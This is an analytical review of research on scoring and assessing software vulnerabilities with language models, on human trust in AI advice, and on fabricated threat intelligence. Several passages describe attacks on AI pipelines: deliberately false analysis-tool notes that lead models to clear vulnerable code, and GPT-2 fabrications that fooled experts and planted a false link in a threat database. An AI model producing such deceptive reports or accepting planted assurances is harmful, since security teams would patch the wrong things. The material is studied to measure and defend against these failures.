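A study of crowd workers is a weaker guide to how professional analysts score vulnerabilities. Even the more skilled participants in an online sample may have less practice than a working analyst, so a finding "across expertise levels" covers only the levels in the sample. Crowd workers also have no network to protect and no colleague who will challenge a score. An experienced analyst may know the product, look up the vendor's notes or remember a similar recent flaw.

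Professionals would not necessarily gain less. They might already notice every word the tool marks, or they might read quickly and benefit from a reminder. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, even regular users usually misjudged scope for cross-site scripting flaws, one of the metrics on which the highlighting tool helped. An experiment with such users could show whether the tool helps them too.

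### How accurately language models choose the values

A language model can propose all eight values for the analyst to accept or correct. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3. Each model scored more than 31,000 CVE entries from the description alone, after seeing two worked examples. A value counted as correct if it matched the one in the public CVE list.

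Some values are so common that a program could do well by always choosing them. The table therefore includes the result of always choosing the most common value.

| Metric | Commonest value every time | Weakest of the six models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 79.0% | 88.0% |
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 77.7% | 84.7% |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 58.5% | 71.6% |
| User interaction | 63.3% | 75.2% | 89.0% |
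| Scope | 67.8% | 69.5% | 76.7% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 55.7% | 78.1% |
| Availability | 39.7% | 51.1% | 68.0% |
| Average | 57.4% | 65.8% | 79.0% |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on every metric except attack vector, where Gemini led with 89.4%. On attack complexity, GPT-5 did less than one point better than always answering Low, and the other five models did worse than always answering Low. GPT-5's next smallest gain over a fixed answer was on scope. Highlighted keywords helped people on both of these metrics and one other, so people using them may have the most to add on attack complexity and scope, where the language models helped least.

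An average of 79% means that about 1.7 of the eight values in each set differed from the reference, so an analyst who accepts the whole set without reading it will often accept at least one disputed judgement. One wrong value can move a flaw from Critical to High.

GPT-5 had lower error rates than the Italian professionals, at 15% against 35% for attack complexity and 11% against 28% for user interaction, but the comparison is unfair to the professionals. They scored a different and much smaller set of flaws, were graded against a different answer key, and were using version 3 of CVSS for the first time. A fair test would give people and models the same new descriptions and compare both with a reference that several experts had agreed on.

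Official scorers don't always match each other either. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JetBrains s.r.o. as of 06/28/2026* (2026), 71.3% of the metric values JetBrains assigned to a sample of 40 flaws matched NIST's. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026), the figure was 79.5% for 22 flaws scored by HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes. For one HackerOne entry, NIST raised confidentiality and integrity from Low to High because the available information listed no limiting factors, though the original scorer may have known of some. Part of a model's 21% error could likewise come from facts that the person who set the reference knew but left out of the description.

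### Why a second model is a poor check

An analyst who doubts one model's answer might ask another, but the second model may also be wrong. In Jafarikhah and colleagues' results, all six models were wrong about availability for 28.7% of entries. If their errors had been independent, all six would have been wrong together on about 0.4%. GPT-5 was wrong on 32% of entries, and in roughly nine out of ten of those cases the other five models were wrong too.

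The paper reports that all six models also got attack complexity wrong together in 17.9% of cases. This cannot be a share of all entries, because GPT-5 was wrong on only 15.3% of them. The availability figure does not have this inconsistency.

Combining the models' answers improved accuracy only slightly. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained programs to predict the correct value of each metric from the six models' answers, and kept the best one for each metric. Average accuracy on entries held back for testing rose to 79.5%, from 78.6% for GPT-5 alone. Accuracy rose most for the Scope metric, by about three percentage points.

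They attribute the shared errors largely to descriptions that omit essential details or use ambiguous phrases. Part of their evidence is GPT-4o's explanations of its own mistakes, which is weak because a model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer. Errors in the reference values would also produce shared "mistakes", as would similar training data. Whatever the cause, agreement among models is much less reassuring than agreement among people who investigated the flaw separately.

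Longer descriptions did not make the models noticeably more accurate, just as longer texts had not helped the students in 2018. Adding the CVE number greatly improved accuracy in a test on 1,000 entries, because the models could recall the published score. Jafarikhah and colleagues therefore left the number out of the main test, although the models may still have recognised some descriptions from their training data. A security team that tests a chatbot on famous vulnerabilities may thus be measuring recall of published scores, and should expect less accurate results on newly disclosed flaws.

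### What examples and special training add

In *AutoCVSS*, Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues (2025) compared general-purpose language models with smaller models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on scored descriptions. They used about 27,000 entries that the NVD published and scored between January 2023 and April 2024, and kept a fifth for testing. The right-hand column shows the average difference between the resulting severity score and the official one.

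| Method | Metric values correct | Average error in score |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe value every time | 59.5% | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 75.7% | 1.32 |
| o3-mini, no examples | 84.6% | 1.20 |
| GPT-4o, 24 similar examples | 91.5% | 0.61 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 92.8% | 0.55 |
| CVEDrill, fine-tuned | 92.9% | 0.55 |

The examples made a large difference. For each new flaw, the system looked up the 24 most similar descriptions in the training set and showed GPT-4o how the NVD had scored them. GPT-4o could then imitate how the NVD scored similar flaws, in addition to applying the rules.

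These figures probably overstate the systems' performance somewhat. Sanvito and colleagues split the entries at random rather than by date, so the test set could contain flaws that closely resemble those in the training set, such as flaws from the same vendor with nearly identical wording. NIST also now adds scores automatically only to entries that meet its criteria, which leaves fewer new examples from a single source. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, describe a shift towards many numbering authorities, whose scores sometimes diverge. A model trained on all of their scores would have to learn several ways of scoring.

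Sanvito and colleagues also let the language models answer "don't know" when a description did not contain enough information, but the models hardly ever did. A person who sees eight definite values therefore gets no warning about which ones the model had to guess.

When a new version of CVSS appears, models have no scored examples to learn from. For version 4.0, the best model, o3-mini with the official definitions in its instructions, chose 78.0% of the metric values correctly, but its severity scores were off by 2.10 points on average. With a shorter instruction, the same model chose 71.5% of the values correctly, but its average error fell to 1.19 points. Some metrics affect the score more than others, so a buyer who compares products by the share of correct values could choose the one with less accurate severity scores.

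Automated scoring is already in public use. *VLAI* (2025) describes a fine-tuned model, built into the online service Vulnerability-Lookup, that predicts a flaw's severity directly from its description before any official score exists. This saves time, but an analyst who disagrees has no individual metric values to dispute.

### Correct answers from indirect cues

*High Accuracy, Low Understanding* (Airey, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Otago in New Zealand, examined whether fine-tuned models base their answers on evidence that matters for CVSS. Airey used several methods to estimate how much each word in a description contributed to a model's answer. The models often reached the correct value from indirect cues rather than from words that justified it.

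Suppose, for example, that most flaws in a certain web plug-in can be exploited only by someone with a user account. A model could learn to answer Low for privileges required whenever the plug-in's name appears. It would usually be right, but it would be wrong about the one flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit, which is the one that matters most to a defender. An analyst who had seen the model score 20 of the plug-in's flaws correctly would have good reason to trust it and no sign that the next one was different.

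Airey also found that overall accuracy hid poor results on rare values. Balanced accuracy reveals this problem by calculating accuracy separately for each possible value and averaging the results. A program that always answered Low for attack complexity would be right on 84% of the entries in Jafarikhah and colleagues' study, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50% because it would get every Low flaw right and every High one wrong.

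In a companion study, Airey found similar uncertainty among human readers and concluded that disagreement often comes from descriptions that contain too little information. Airey recommends that models support decisions by showing where a description is ambiguous. Marking missing information would show analysts what to find out, while marking the words behind a model's answer could make a lucky guess look well founded.

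### When the model has already read the other tool's output

Security teams also use static-analysis tools, which look for flaws in program code without running it. Some pipelines pass the tool's output to a language model, which then classifies the code as safe or flawed. If both classify the code as safe, a person may count the results as two independent assessments. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether the model's assessment remains independent of the tool's. The task was to find flaws in code rather than score their severity.

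Liu and Gao used pairs of C or C++ functions, which are short units of code. One version in each pair had a known vulnerability, and the other had the repair. They gave models notes from an analysis tool, some of which they had secretly made false. A false assurance stated that the vulnerable version had the safety check it was missing, sometimes citing a line that performed no such check. A false alarm stated that the repaired version lacked its check. The model could have found either error by reading the code.

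The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the 83 vulnerable functions when the notes were true, but only 64% when they contained false assurances. Unexpectedly, it correctly cleared more of the 67 repaired functions with false alarms (79%) than with true notes (67%). The alarm led it to look at the operation, where it found the check that the note had wrongly described as missing.

Some models call nearly everything vulnerable, so a false alarm can't push them much further. To allow for this, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

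Assurance shift = P(safe, false assurance) − P(safe, true notes)

Alarm shift = P(vulnerable, false alarm) − P(vulnerable, true notes)

Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

P is the share of verdicts of that kind. Assuming every answer contained a verdict, deepseek-chat's assurance shift was 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 and its alarm shift was 0.21 − 0.33 = −0.12. Its asymmetry was therefore 0.23. A model that followed both kinds of note equally would have an asymmetry of zero.

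The researchers then settled on their hypothesis before testing seven more models, including several from 2026. The average asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. False assurances lowered accuracy on vulnerable functions by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven models, but two of the models tested earlier still found about nine in ten vulnerable functions despite them. All eleven configurations used models from Chinese companies, and the seven later models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so other models and settings may behave differently.

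A model's agreement with a tool can falsely reassure the person relying on them if the model has been given the tool's notes. Suppose a tool wrongly declares 100 vulnerable functions safe and passes its notes to a model like deepseek-chat. Someone who took the 25% miss rate with true notes as the model's independent error rate would expect it to miss 25 of them. At the 36% miss rate with false assurances, it would miss 36, and each time the person would see the tool and the model agree. Getting the model's verdict before giving it the notes would provide a more independent opinion. The tool and the model could still miss the same flaw for other reasons, such as code that looks safe unless one knows how another part of the program calls it.

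Telling the model to be careful did not work reliably, since even the best such instruction worked on the first set of functions but failed on the next. Liu and Gao had more success when they asked the model to check each note against the code in a separate step and then showed it which claims had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances, without reducing it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

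## A Dutch experiment that attributed advice to an expert or an AI

People may treat the same recommendation differently if they think an AI made it. Van Gerwen and colleagues tested this in a 2026 experiment with 57 master's students in computer science. Each student read eight real advisories from the Dutch government's National Cyber Security Centre. Every advisory ended with a recommendation to rate the likelihood of exploitation as medium or high. The researchers attributed some recommendations to a senior analyst and others to an algorithm. They made about half of the recommendations contradict the centre's own rating.

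The students disagreed more often with advice attributed to an AI than with advice attributed to an expert, but they did not reliably reject the wrong recommendations. Students with security experience accepted more of the advice, and the researchers found no sign that they were better at telling correct from incorrect advice.

### How the Dutch centre rates likelihood

The centre gives each vulnerability two ratings, one for how likely attackers are to exploit it and one for how much damage they could do. For likelihood, its staff answer ten questions and add up the points. A total of 10 to 18 is low, 19 to 27 is medium, and 28 to 38 is high.

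The table applies the questions to an invented advisory about software that attackers can reach over the internet. When the centre first publishes the advisory, no attack code is available. A week later, someone releases a proof of concept, code that demonstrates an attack but may need more work before criminals can use it.

| Question | Answers and points | First version | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
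| Is the flaw present in the standard configuration? | No 1; yes or unclear 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Is exploit code available? | None 1; proof of concept 4; working exploit 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Are technical details available? | None 1; some 2; complete 3 | 2 | 2 |
| What access does an attacker need? | Physical 1; local network 4; internet 6 | 6 | 6 |
| What credentials does an attacker need? | Administrator 1; user 2; none 4 | 4 | 4 |
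| How complex is the attack? | Complex 1; average 2; simple 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Must a user do something? | Complex action 1; simple action 3; nothing 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Are attackers already exploiting the flaw? | No 1; on a limited scale 2; on a large scale 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Does the centre expect exploitation soon? | No 1; yes 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Is there a solution? | Older than two months 1; up to two months old 2; none 3 | 2 | 2 |
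| Total | | 26 (medium) | 29 (high) |

The new code adds three points and moves the advisory from medium to high. News that attackers had begun to use the flaw on a limited scale would add only one point. The total would then be 27, which is still medium, unless the centre also changed its answer about exploitation in the near future.

That answer can decide the rating when a score is near the boundary. If the centre's staff had expected attacks from the start, the first version would have scored 28 and been rated high without any new evidence. Van Gerwen and colleagues point out that two or three of the answers rest on expert judgement. An organisation that uses the rating therefore has to trust the centre's experts, much as a user of EPSS has to trust a model.

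The total also combines lasting properties of the flaw, such as the access an attacker needs, with news that can change from day to day. CVSS excludes such news from its base score.

### Eight advisories and two advisers

The researchers took the first eight advisories that met their criteria. Each concerned a single main vulnerability, had a high damage rating, and had moved from medium to high likelihood as new intelligence arrived. To hide the answer, the researchers removed the centre's ratings and any CVSS scores. They also cut details such as version numbers. They kept the intelligence and named its source where the original did. They showed later updates as a dated log. When an advisory served as a medium-likelihood case, students saw only the intelligence the centre had when it chose that rating.

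The human adviser was "A. Milliband", a senior risk analyst with over 15 years of experience. The AI was "HackHunter", described as "an established ML [machine learning] algorithm with high accuracy scores". The researchers actually set every recommendation themselves, either by repeating the centre's rating (called "right" below) or by switching it (called "wrong").

The day before the experiment, the students had 90 minutes of teaching on threat intelligence and another 90 on vulnerability risk assessment, plus practice with the matrix. In the experiment, they had up to two hours for the eight advisories and could consult the training material. For each advisory, they assessed the likelihood, explained their answer and rated how biased the report and its recommendation seemed. The researchers also checked whether the students knew who had made each recommendation. Only one student failed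 one of these checks.

### More disagreement with the AI

Van Gerwen and colleagues used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. Here the outcome was disagreement with the recommendation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × AI source + b₂ × wrong recommendation + b₃ × ML experience + b₄ × security experience

In this equation, p is the probability that a student disagrees, and each factor is 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio.

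| Factor | Coefficient | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI source | 0.65 | 1.92 | 1.31 to 2.82 | 0.001 |
| Wrong recommendation | 0.35 | 1.42 | 0.97 to 2.09 | 0.071 |
| Some ML experience | 0.13 | 1.14 | 0.75 to 1.72 | 0.549 |
| Some security experience | −0.71 | 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.78 | 0.003 |

The odds of disagreement were nearly twice as high when the advice came from the AI (an odds ratio of 1.92). In percentage terms, students disagreed with the AI more often by about 16 points, or one extra rejection for every six recommendations, which is less than twice as often. This gap is an estimate because the published table leaves out the baseline, b₀. The table's fit statistics, a log-likelihood of −297.63 and a pseudo R² of 0.038, imply that students disagreed with either about 41% or about 59% of the 456 recommendations, assuming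 the usual definition of pseudo R². If the total was 41%, they disagreed with roughly 34% of the analyst's recommendations and 49% of the AI's. If it was 59%, they disagreed with roughly 51% and 67%.

The researchers had predicted more disagreement with the AI, based on the perfect automation schema, a theory that people expect algorithms to be almost flawless. The theory doesn't fit the result well. People who expect near-perfection should accept an algorithm's advice at first and lose trust once they see it fail. Wrong recommendations would then increase disagreement more for the AI than for the analyst, but the regression has no term for that difference.

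Experience with machine learning had no clear effect, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include either a moderate decrease or a moderate increase in disagreement. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) theorise that knowledge of AI influences automation bias together with trust and other factors. A single yes-or-no variable in a small sample could easily miss such a relationship.

### No difference in perceived bias

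Although the students rejected more of the advice attributed to an AI, they did not rate it as more biased. The bias rating was the average of four questionnaire items scored from 1 to 5, including "The overall final recommendation looks biased". In a second regression, attributing the advice to an AI changed this rating by 0.005 points, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.14. Ratings were 0.58 points higher when students disagreed with the recommendation. They may have called advice biased because they disagreed with it, or disagreed because it looked biased. The experiment can't show which, because students gave both answers about the same advisory.

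Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, especially in a small study. The researchers therefore ran an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption, that the two groups differ by at least a set margin, and asks whether the data rule this out. They borrowed the margin from drug regulation, where two products count as equivalent if:

0.8 × x < y and y < x / 0.8

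Here x and y are the results for the two products, which in this experiment are the bias ratings for the analyst and the AI. The method tests each inequality separately and uses the less favourable result. Both p-values for the source were far below 0.05, so the ratings passed.

This margin is wide for a five-point scale. If the analyst's average rating was 3, any average between 2.4 and 3.75 for the AI would count as equivalent. That range would include a difference of 0.58 points, the size associated with disagreement. The narrow interval from the regression is better evidence that the source made little difference to perceived bias.

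Van Gerwen and colleagues conclude that their participants were "algorithm neutral" in judging bias, and argue that this counters simple accounts of widespread algorithm aversion. Their argument holds only for what the students said about the advice. The same students treated the two advisers differently when making decisions, and a security team that relied on a questionnaire would have missed that difference.

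### Wrong recommendations and security experience

Students disagreed somewhat more often when the recommendation was wrong, but the confidence interval includes no difference. If they disagreed with 41% of the advice overall, the estimate means that they accepted about 63% of the right recommendations and 54% of the wrong ones. If they disagreed with 59%, they accepted about 46% and 37%. In both cases, they accepted a right recommendation or rejected a wrong one only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for someone flipping a coin. The confidence interval for the 54% runs from just under 50% to about 59%.

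Students with some security experience accepted about 17 percentage points more of the recommendations than students with none. The researchers found no significant interaction between experience and whether the recommendation was wrong, so experience did not clearly make students more selective. They could have missed a real difference, because a sample of this size would reliably detect only a very large one, with an odds ratio of about three.

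In some of the research from other fields that the paper reviews, people who know a subject well rely on their own knowledge and discount an algorithm's advice. In this experiment, students with security experience disagreed less with the advice they received. But the regression combines advice attributed to the expert and to the AI, so it does not show whether experience made students more willing to follow the AI in particular.

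Whether this extra agreement is harmful depends on how good the advice is. In the experiment, about half of the recommendations were wrong. If experience raised acceptance of right and wrong advice equally, 17 more acceptances per 100 recommendations would include eight or nine wrong ones, and the students would have gained nothing. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the same increase would include about 15 right recommendations and two wrong ones. If the students' aversion to the AI led them to reject 16 more recommendations per 100 from such a tool, they would lose about 14 right ones to avoid two errors.

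There are also reasons not to judge the students too harshly. A wrong recommendation was only one category away from the centre's rating, and in the invented advisory above, one debatable answer was enough to cause that difference. A student who expected attacks soon could reasonably defend a high rating where the centre had chosen medium. The centre later raised all eight advisories to high, so a "wrong" recommendation of high for an early version matched the final rating. Students might have rejected the AI's advice much more often if it had recommended low for a flaw that criminals were already exploiting.

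The experiment could not include the opposite case, in which new intelligence makes a threat look less serious, because the centre never downgrades its advisories. It therefore provides little evidence about whether people notice when an AI keeps treating an old threat as urgent.

### Other explanations for the results

The two advisers also differed in their stated credentials. The analyst had a name, a senior job and over 15 years of experience, while the AI had "high accuracy scores", with no number and no information about who had tested it. A student might reasonably prefer the analyst on that evidence without disliking algorithms in general. Van Gerwen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether students reacted to the label or to what they assumed about quality, transparency or accountability. A fairer comparison would give both advisers the same stated record, such as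 85 correct ratings out of 100.

In the first group of students, the source was also tied to the rating it recommended. According to the published schedule for that group, the analyst always recommended medium and the AI always recommended high:

| Adviser | Centre's rating | Recommendation | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Medium | Medium | Right |
| Analyst | High | Medium | Wrong |
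| AI | High | High | Right |
| AI | Medium | High | Wrong |

Students who tended to choose medium would therefore have appeared averse to the AI. The notes to the schedule also define the four remaining combinations, in which the analyst recommends high and the AI medium, so the second group may have received those. If it did, and the groups were of similar size, this bias would largely cancel out when the researchers combined them. A regression that included the recommended rating as a factor would distinguish a preference for medium from an aversion to the AI.

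The finding about security experience is weaker still. Students reported their own experience, and most had none or had gained it only at university. The article also says that 60% of the students had no security experience and that 51% had some, which cannot both be correct. The researchers recruited one group with a background in risk assessment and another in machine learning, from different universities in consecutive years, and changed the procedure slightly between the two sessions. Differences between the groups could therefore explain part of the apparent effect of security experience.

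Each student also contributed eight answers, and the regression has no term for the individual student. Some people are more agreeable than others, so eight answers from one person carry less information about the effects of experience than single answers from eight people. A standard correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per person and ρ measures how similar one person's answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With eight answers and a hypothetical ρ of 0.2, the variance would be 2.4 times as large. The p-value for security experience would then rise from 0.003 to about 0.05. This problem affects the comparison between the AI and the analyst less, because each student received advice from both.

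The four factors together predicted the students' answers poorly. The model's pseudo R² was only 0.038, where zero would mean it did no better than assuming the same chance of disagreement every time. Differences between individual students and advisories may account for much of the remaining variation. The source of advice can affect decisions on average and still predict poorly what a particular analyst will do with a particular report.

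The experiment also had no condition without advice, so nobody knows how many of the students' mistakes the wrong recommendations caused.

### Students and professionals

Van Gerwen and colleagues call the study a "plausibility probe", meaning a first check on whether the question deserves larger experiments. They defend the use of students by citing research in which students and professionals performed similarly at a task that was new to both, and a comparison in which 89% of computer science students answered every programming question in a set correctly, against 27% of people recruited from crowdsourcing platforms. This evidence supports using the students as stand-ins for new analysts with technical training. An analyst who has used the same tool for a year, by contrast, knows how often it was right, can ask colleagues about it, and may have to answer for a mistake. The students had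 no such history with HackHunter, and their only reward for taking part was a bonus worth less than 2% of a course grade.

Some evidence suggests that aversion to AI advice is not confined to students. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a system that recommends targets. The study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage, but the aversion was weaker when the system included features that explained its output. Deciding whether to kill people is very different from deciding how urgently to patch software, so the effect is unlikely to be the same size in security work. Still, the larger sample and working users make it less likely that the aversion in the Dutch experiment was peculiar to two university courses.

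### When people believe a human was involved

The Dutch experiment attributed the advice to either a human or an AI, but many real reports come from both. An AI may write the first draft, and an analyst may then carefully check, skim or merely approve it.

Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security, looked at this mixed case in a paper for the 2022 *14th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, run by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Military professionals and workshop participants responded to an invented cyber conflict. According to van Gerwen and colleagues' summary, experts were averse to intelligence from an algorithm unless they believed that humans were in the loop. The information was the same in both cases.

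*Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) reports two experiments on how decision-makers respond to AI in cyber conflict. Technical expertise helped participants judge how useful and credible input was, which Whyte takes as a sign that training can overcome bias. Believing that humans were involved in the process weakened this advantage and made participants willing to act on less information. Whyte calls this worrying because effective human oversight is hard to build.

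Technical experts in Whyte's experiments were better at judging credibility, while the Dutch students with security experience were only more inclined to agree with the advice. The participants and tasks were so different that both results could be correct. Whyte's experts had to weigh intelligence during a conflict, while the students had to choose between two adjacent ratings after three hours of lectures and a little practice. Few of the students had any professional experience. But professional knowledge does not guarantee good judgement of threat intelligence. In another experiment, cybersecurity experts accepted fabricated reports as readily as genuine ones.

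For a security team, Whyte's findings matter most when a report carries a note such as "reviewed by an analyst". Researchers could test the effect of such a note by giving working analysts the same right and wrong recommendations, labelled as written by a human, by an AI, or by an AI with human review. If analysts accepted more wrong recommendations when the AI label mentioned human review, the note would be making them less careful. The note would be more informative if the reviewer stated what they had checked, for example that they had confirmed the affected versions but not tested the exploit.

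## Machine-written threat reports and whether experts detect false ones

In January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group discovered that government-backed attackers had created fake accounts and blog posts about software exploits to target security researchers. Soon afterwards, *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) tested whether professionals could tell genuine threat intelligence from text made up by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The professionals did no better than guessing. GPT-2 is very weak by present standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but a limited search found no later experiment that gave practitioners fabricated reports from a newer model.

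### Ten professionals and 560 judgements

Ranade and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on public security writing, then had it continue the opening sentences of genuine texts. One output correctly called APT41 a state-sponsored espionage group but placed it in Moscow, although the group is Chinese. Another named a real WordPress plug-in but gave the wrong version and type of attack.

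The ten judges were security professionals and threat hunters, who search networks for hidden intrusions. They had 2 to 30 years of operational experience, with an average of 15. Each judge labelled 28 genuine and 28 fabricated texts as true or fake, without using a search engine. No judge saw both a genuine text and the fabrication that shared its opening.

| Type of text | Labelled true | Labelled fake |
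|---|---|---|
| Genuine (280 judgements) | 206 (73.6%) | 74 (26.4%) |
| Fabricated (280 judgements) | 220 (78.6%) | 60 (21.4%) |

The judges accepted the fabrications slightly more often than the genuine texts, but the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. They were right in 266 of 560 cases, or 47.5%. The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which contradicts its own counts. The lower figure would mean that the judges found the fabrications more convincing than the genuine texts, while the counts show only that they could not tell the two apart.

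If 100 of every 10,000 incoming reports were fabricated and readers judged them as these professionals did, they would discard 21 fabricated reports and about 2,600 genuine ones. Roughly 1% of the reports they kept would still be fabricated, the same share as before.

### The clues that readers had

Ranade and colleagues compared the texts that the judges accepted with those they rejected, but did not publish the judges' reasons. The fabrications that the judges caught contained more language errors. Most of the fabrications paired products with unrelated attack methods, yet judges tended to accept them if the sentences read well. Judges tended to reject texts that gave little context.

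A newer model makes far fewer language errors, so readers who relied on those errors would probably catch even fewer fabrications. But analysts in 2026 know that machines can write convincing reports and may be more suspicious. That would help only if they doubted false reports more than genuine ones.

The experiment had no novices, so it cannot show whether 15 years of experience helped. It also measured belief rather than reliance, because participants did not have to block an address or patch a server based on a text. An analyst at work could have looked up APT41 and quickly found the mistake.

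Ranade and colleagues ran a fabricated text through software that extracts facts from threat reports into a searchable database. The database then linked the SolarWinds attack, a real compromise of network-monitoring software, to a method that appeared only in the fabricated text. An analyst searching the database would find the false link but not the awkward wording that might have raised suspicion.

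A later evaluation, *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), asked three security analysts to accept or reject model outputs on tasks such as identifying an attacker and recommending a response. The analysts accepted more outputs from the stronger general-purpose models. This suggests how useful the outputs looked to practitioners, but the evaluation did not plant false reports to test whether the analysts would notice them.

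### How long reports mislead a model

A machine summary can be wrong without any attempt to deceive. A report about one campaign often mentions other groups that use the same methods, or older attacks by the same group, and a model's summary can wrongly include these as part of the campaign.

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports about campaigns between 2008 and 2020. The reports averaged 3,009 words. The table gives the range of scores across the three models without worked examples. Precision is the share of listed items that were correct, and recall is the share of correct items the model found.

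| Item to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the attack group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Attack method | 53–68% | 74–83% |

If a patching team received ten CVE numbers from such a summary, about three would not belong to the campaign. The summary would also omit about one in ten of the vulnerabilities that did belong to it.

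Four earlier studies used passages averaging 18 to 106 words, and the three that reported precision found it to be between 83% and 89%. Mezzi and colleagues argue that short passages make the task look easier than it is. This is plausible, but the studies also used different data, so length may not explain the whole gap. Extra training improved Gemini's extraction of attack methods but made all three models worse at naming the group.

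### Three kinds of failure

*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, alongside models built for security work, and sorted the errors into three groups. The percentages are shares of the whole data set, and they overlap because one answer can fail in several ways.

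| Failure | General-purpose models | Security models |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious links from superficial details | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| Contradictory sources | 35.9% | 26.4% |
| Poor generalization to new threats | 33.7% | 31.1% |

Microsoft's monthly security bulletins list many vulnerabilities. When a threat report cited a Windows vulnerability known as PrintNightmare, GPT-5 wrongly treated all the vulnerabilities in the same bulletin as part of the campaign. A reader would see a long list of real flaws described as exploited, with nothing to show that most had no connection to the attack.

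**Contradictory sources.** In 2021, a group called Hafnium broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers. Some advisories claimed that the patches fully dealt with the threat. Others warned that web shells, small programs that let an attacker back in, could remain on a patched server. The conflict led one system to overstate how well the patches protected servers. A user who trusted its report might never search a patched server for web shells.

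In 2023, attackers exploited a new flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. A model underestimated the likely impact because it based its forecast on typical ransomware cases with a single victim, but the damage spread through suppliers such as Zellis to organisations such as the BBC. Because the forecast would have been sensible for an ordinary attack, a reader could have wrongly concluded that a company without MOVEit was not at risk.

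Meng and colleagues could not inspect every answer by hand. They found most of the failures by measuring how similar the answers were to reference texts, then classified the failures using language models, including some of those being tested. People checked samples and settled disagreements. The percentages are therefore rough, although the distribution was close to the one human annotators produced.

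The researchers then tried remedies, such as ordering sources by date and requiring evidence for each claim. Among general-purpose models, errors from conflicting reports fell from 25.4% to 4.2%. Errors on unfamiliar attack patterns fell less, from 22.3% to 7.9%. Better document handling can expose disagreements between advisories, but a model still lacks facts about attacks that nobody has documented yet.

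### Clear writing with weak sourcing

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a test based on the daily work of Microsoft's threat intelligence staff to compare GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models with further security training. These models are old by late 2026, so the results may understate what current ones can do.

The models rarely rejected an article that analysts considered worth pursuing, but analysts had rejected at least 60% of the articles the models accepted. The models did much worse at matching an attacker's behaviour to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. Only 35% of the techniques o3-mini listed matched the experts' labels, and it found only 18% of the techniques the experts had identified.

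Chen and colleagues also had a language model score the models' written explanations from 1 to 5, using criteria the researchers had refined with security experts. The table shows the scores for o3-mini.

| Criterion | Who carried out the attack | How the attack happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Coherence | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Accuracy | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Attribution to sources | 3.0 | 4.4 |

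The model wrote about attackers almost as clearly as it wrote about attacks, but with less accuracy and much weaker sourcing. A reader who judged the passages by their prose would trust them equally. However, the scores for passages about attackers may contain a copying error, because they are almost identical to those of the further-trained GPT-4o on all six criteria.

The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) contrasts these results with earlier work in which GPT-4o beat human experts on structured knowledge questions. Answering questions about known attacks is a different task from writing a dependable report from several sources. The review also notes that Chen and colleagues' benchmark tested language models alone, without the search tools and checking steps that an AI agent can use.

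### Inconsistency and overconfidence

Mezzi and colleagues call language models inconsistent, but the variation they measured was small. They ran each task ten times with settings that minimise randomness. The intervals around average performance were at most two percentage points wide for extracting facts from reports, and at most six for describing a group without a report. But averages can hide changes in individual answers. Two runs could miss different vulnerabilities in different reports and still get the same total score, so an analyst who asked twice about one report could get two different lists of flaws to patch.

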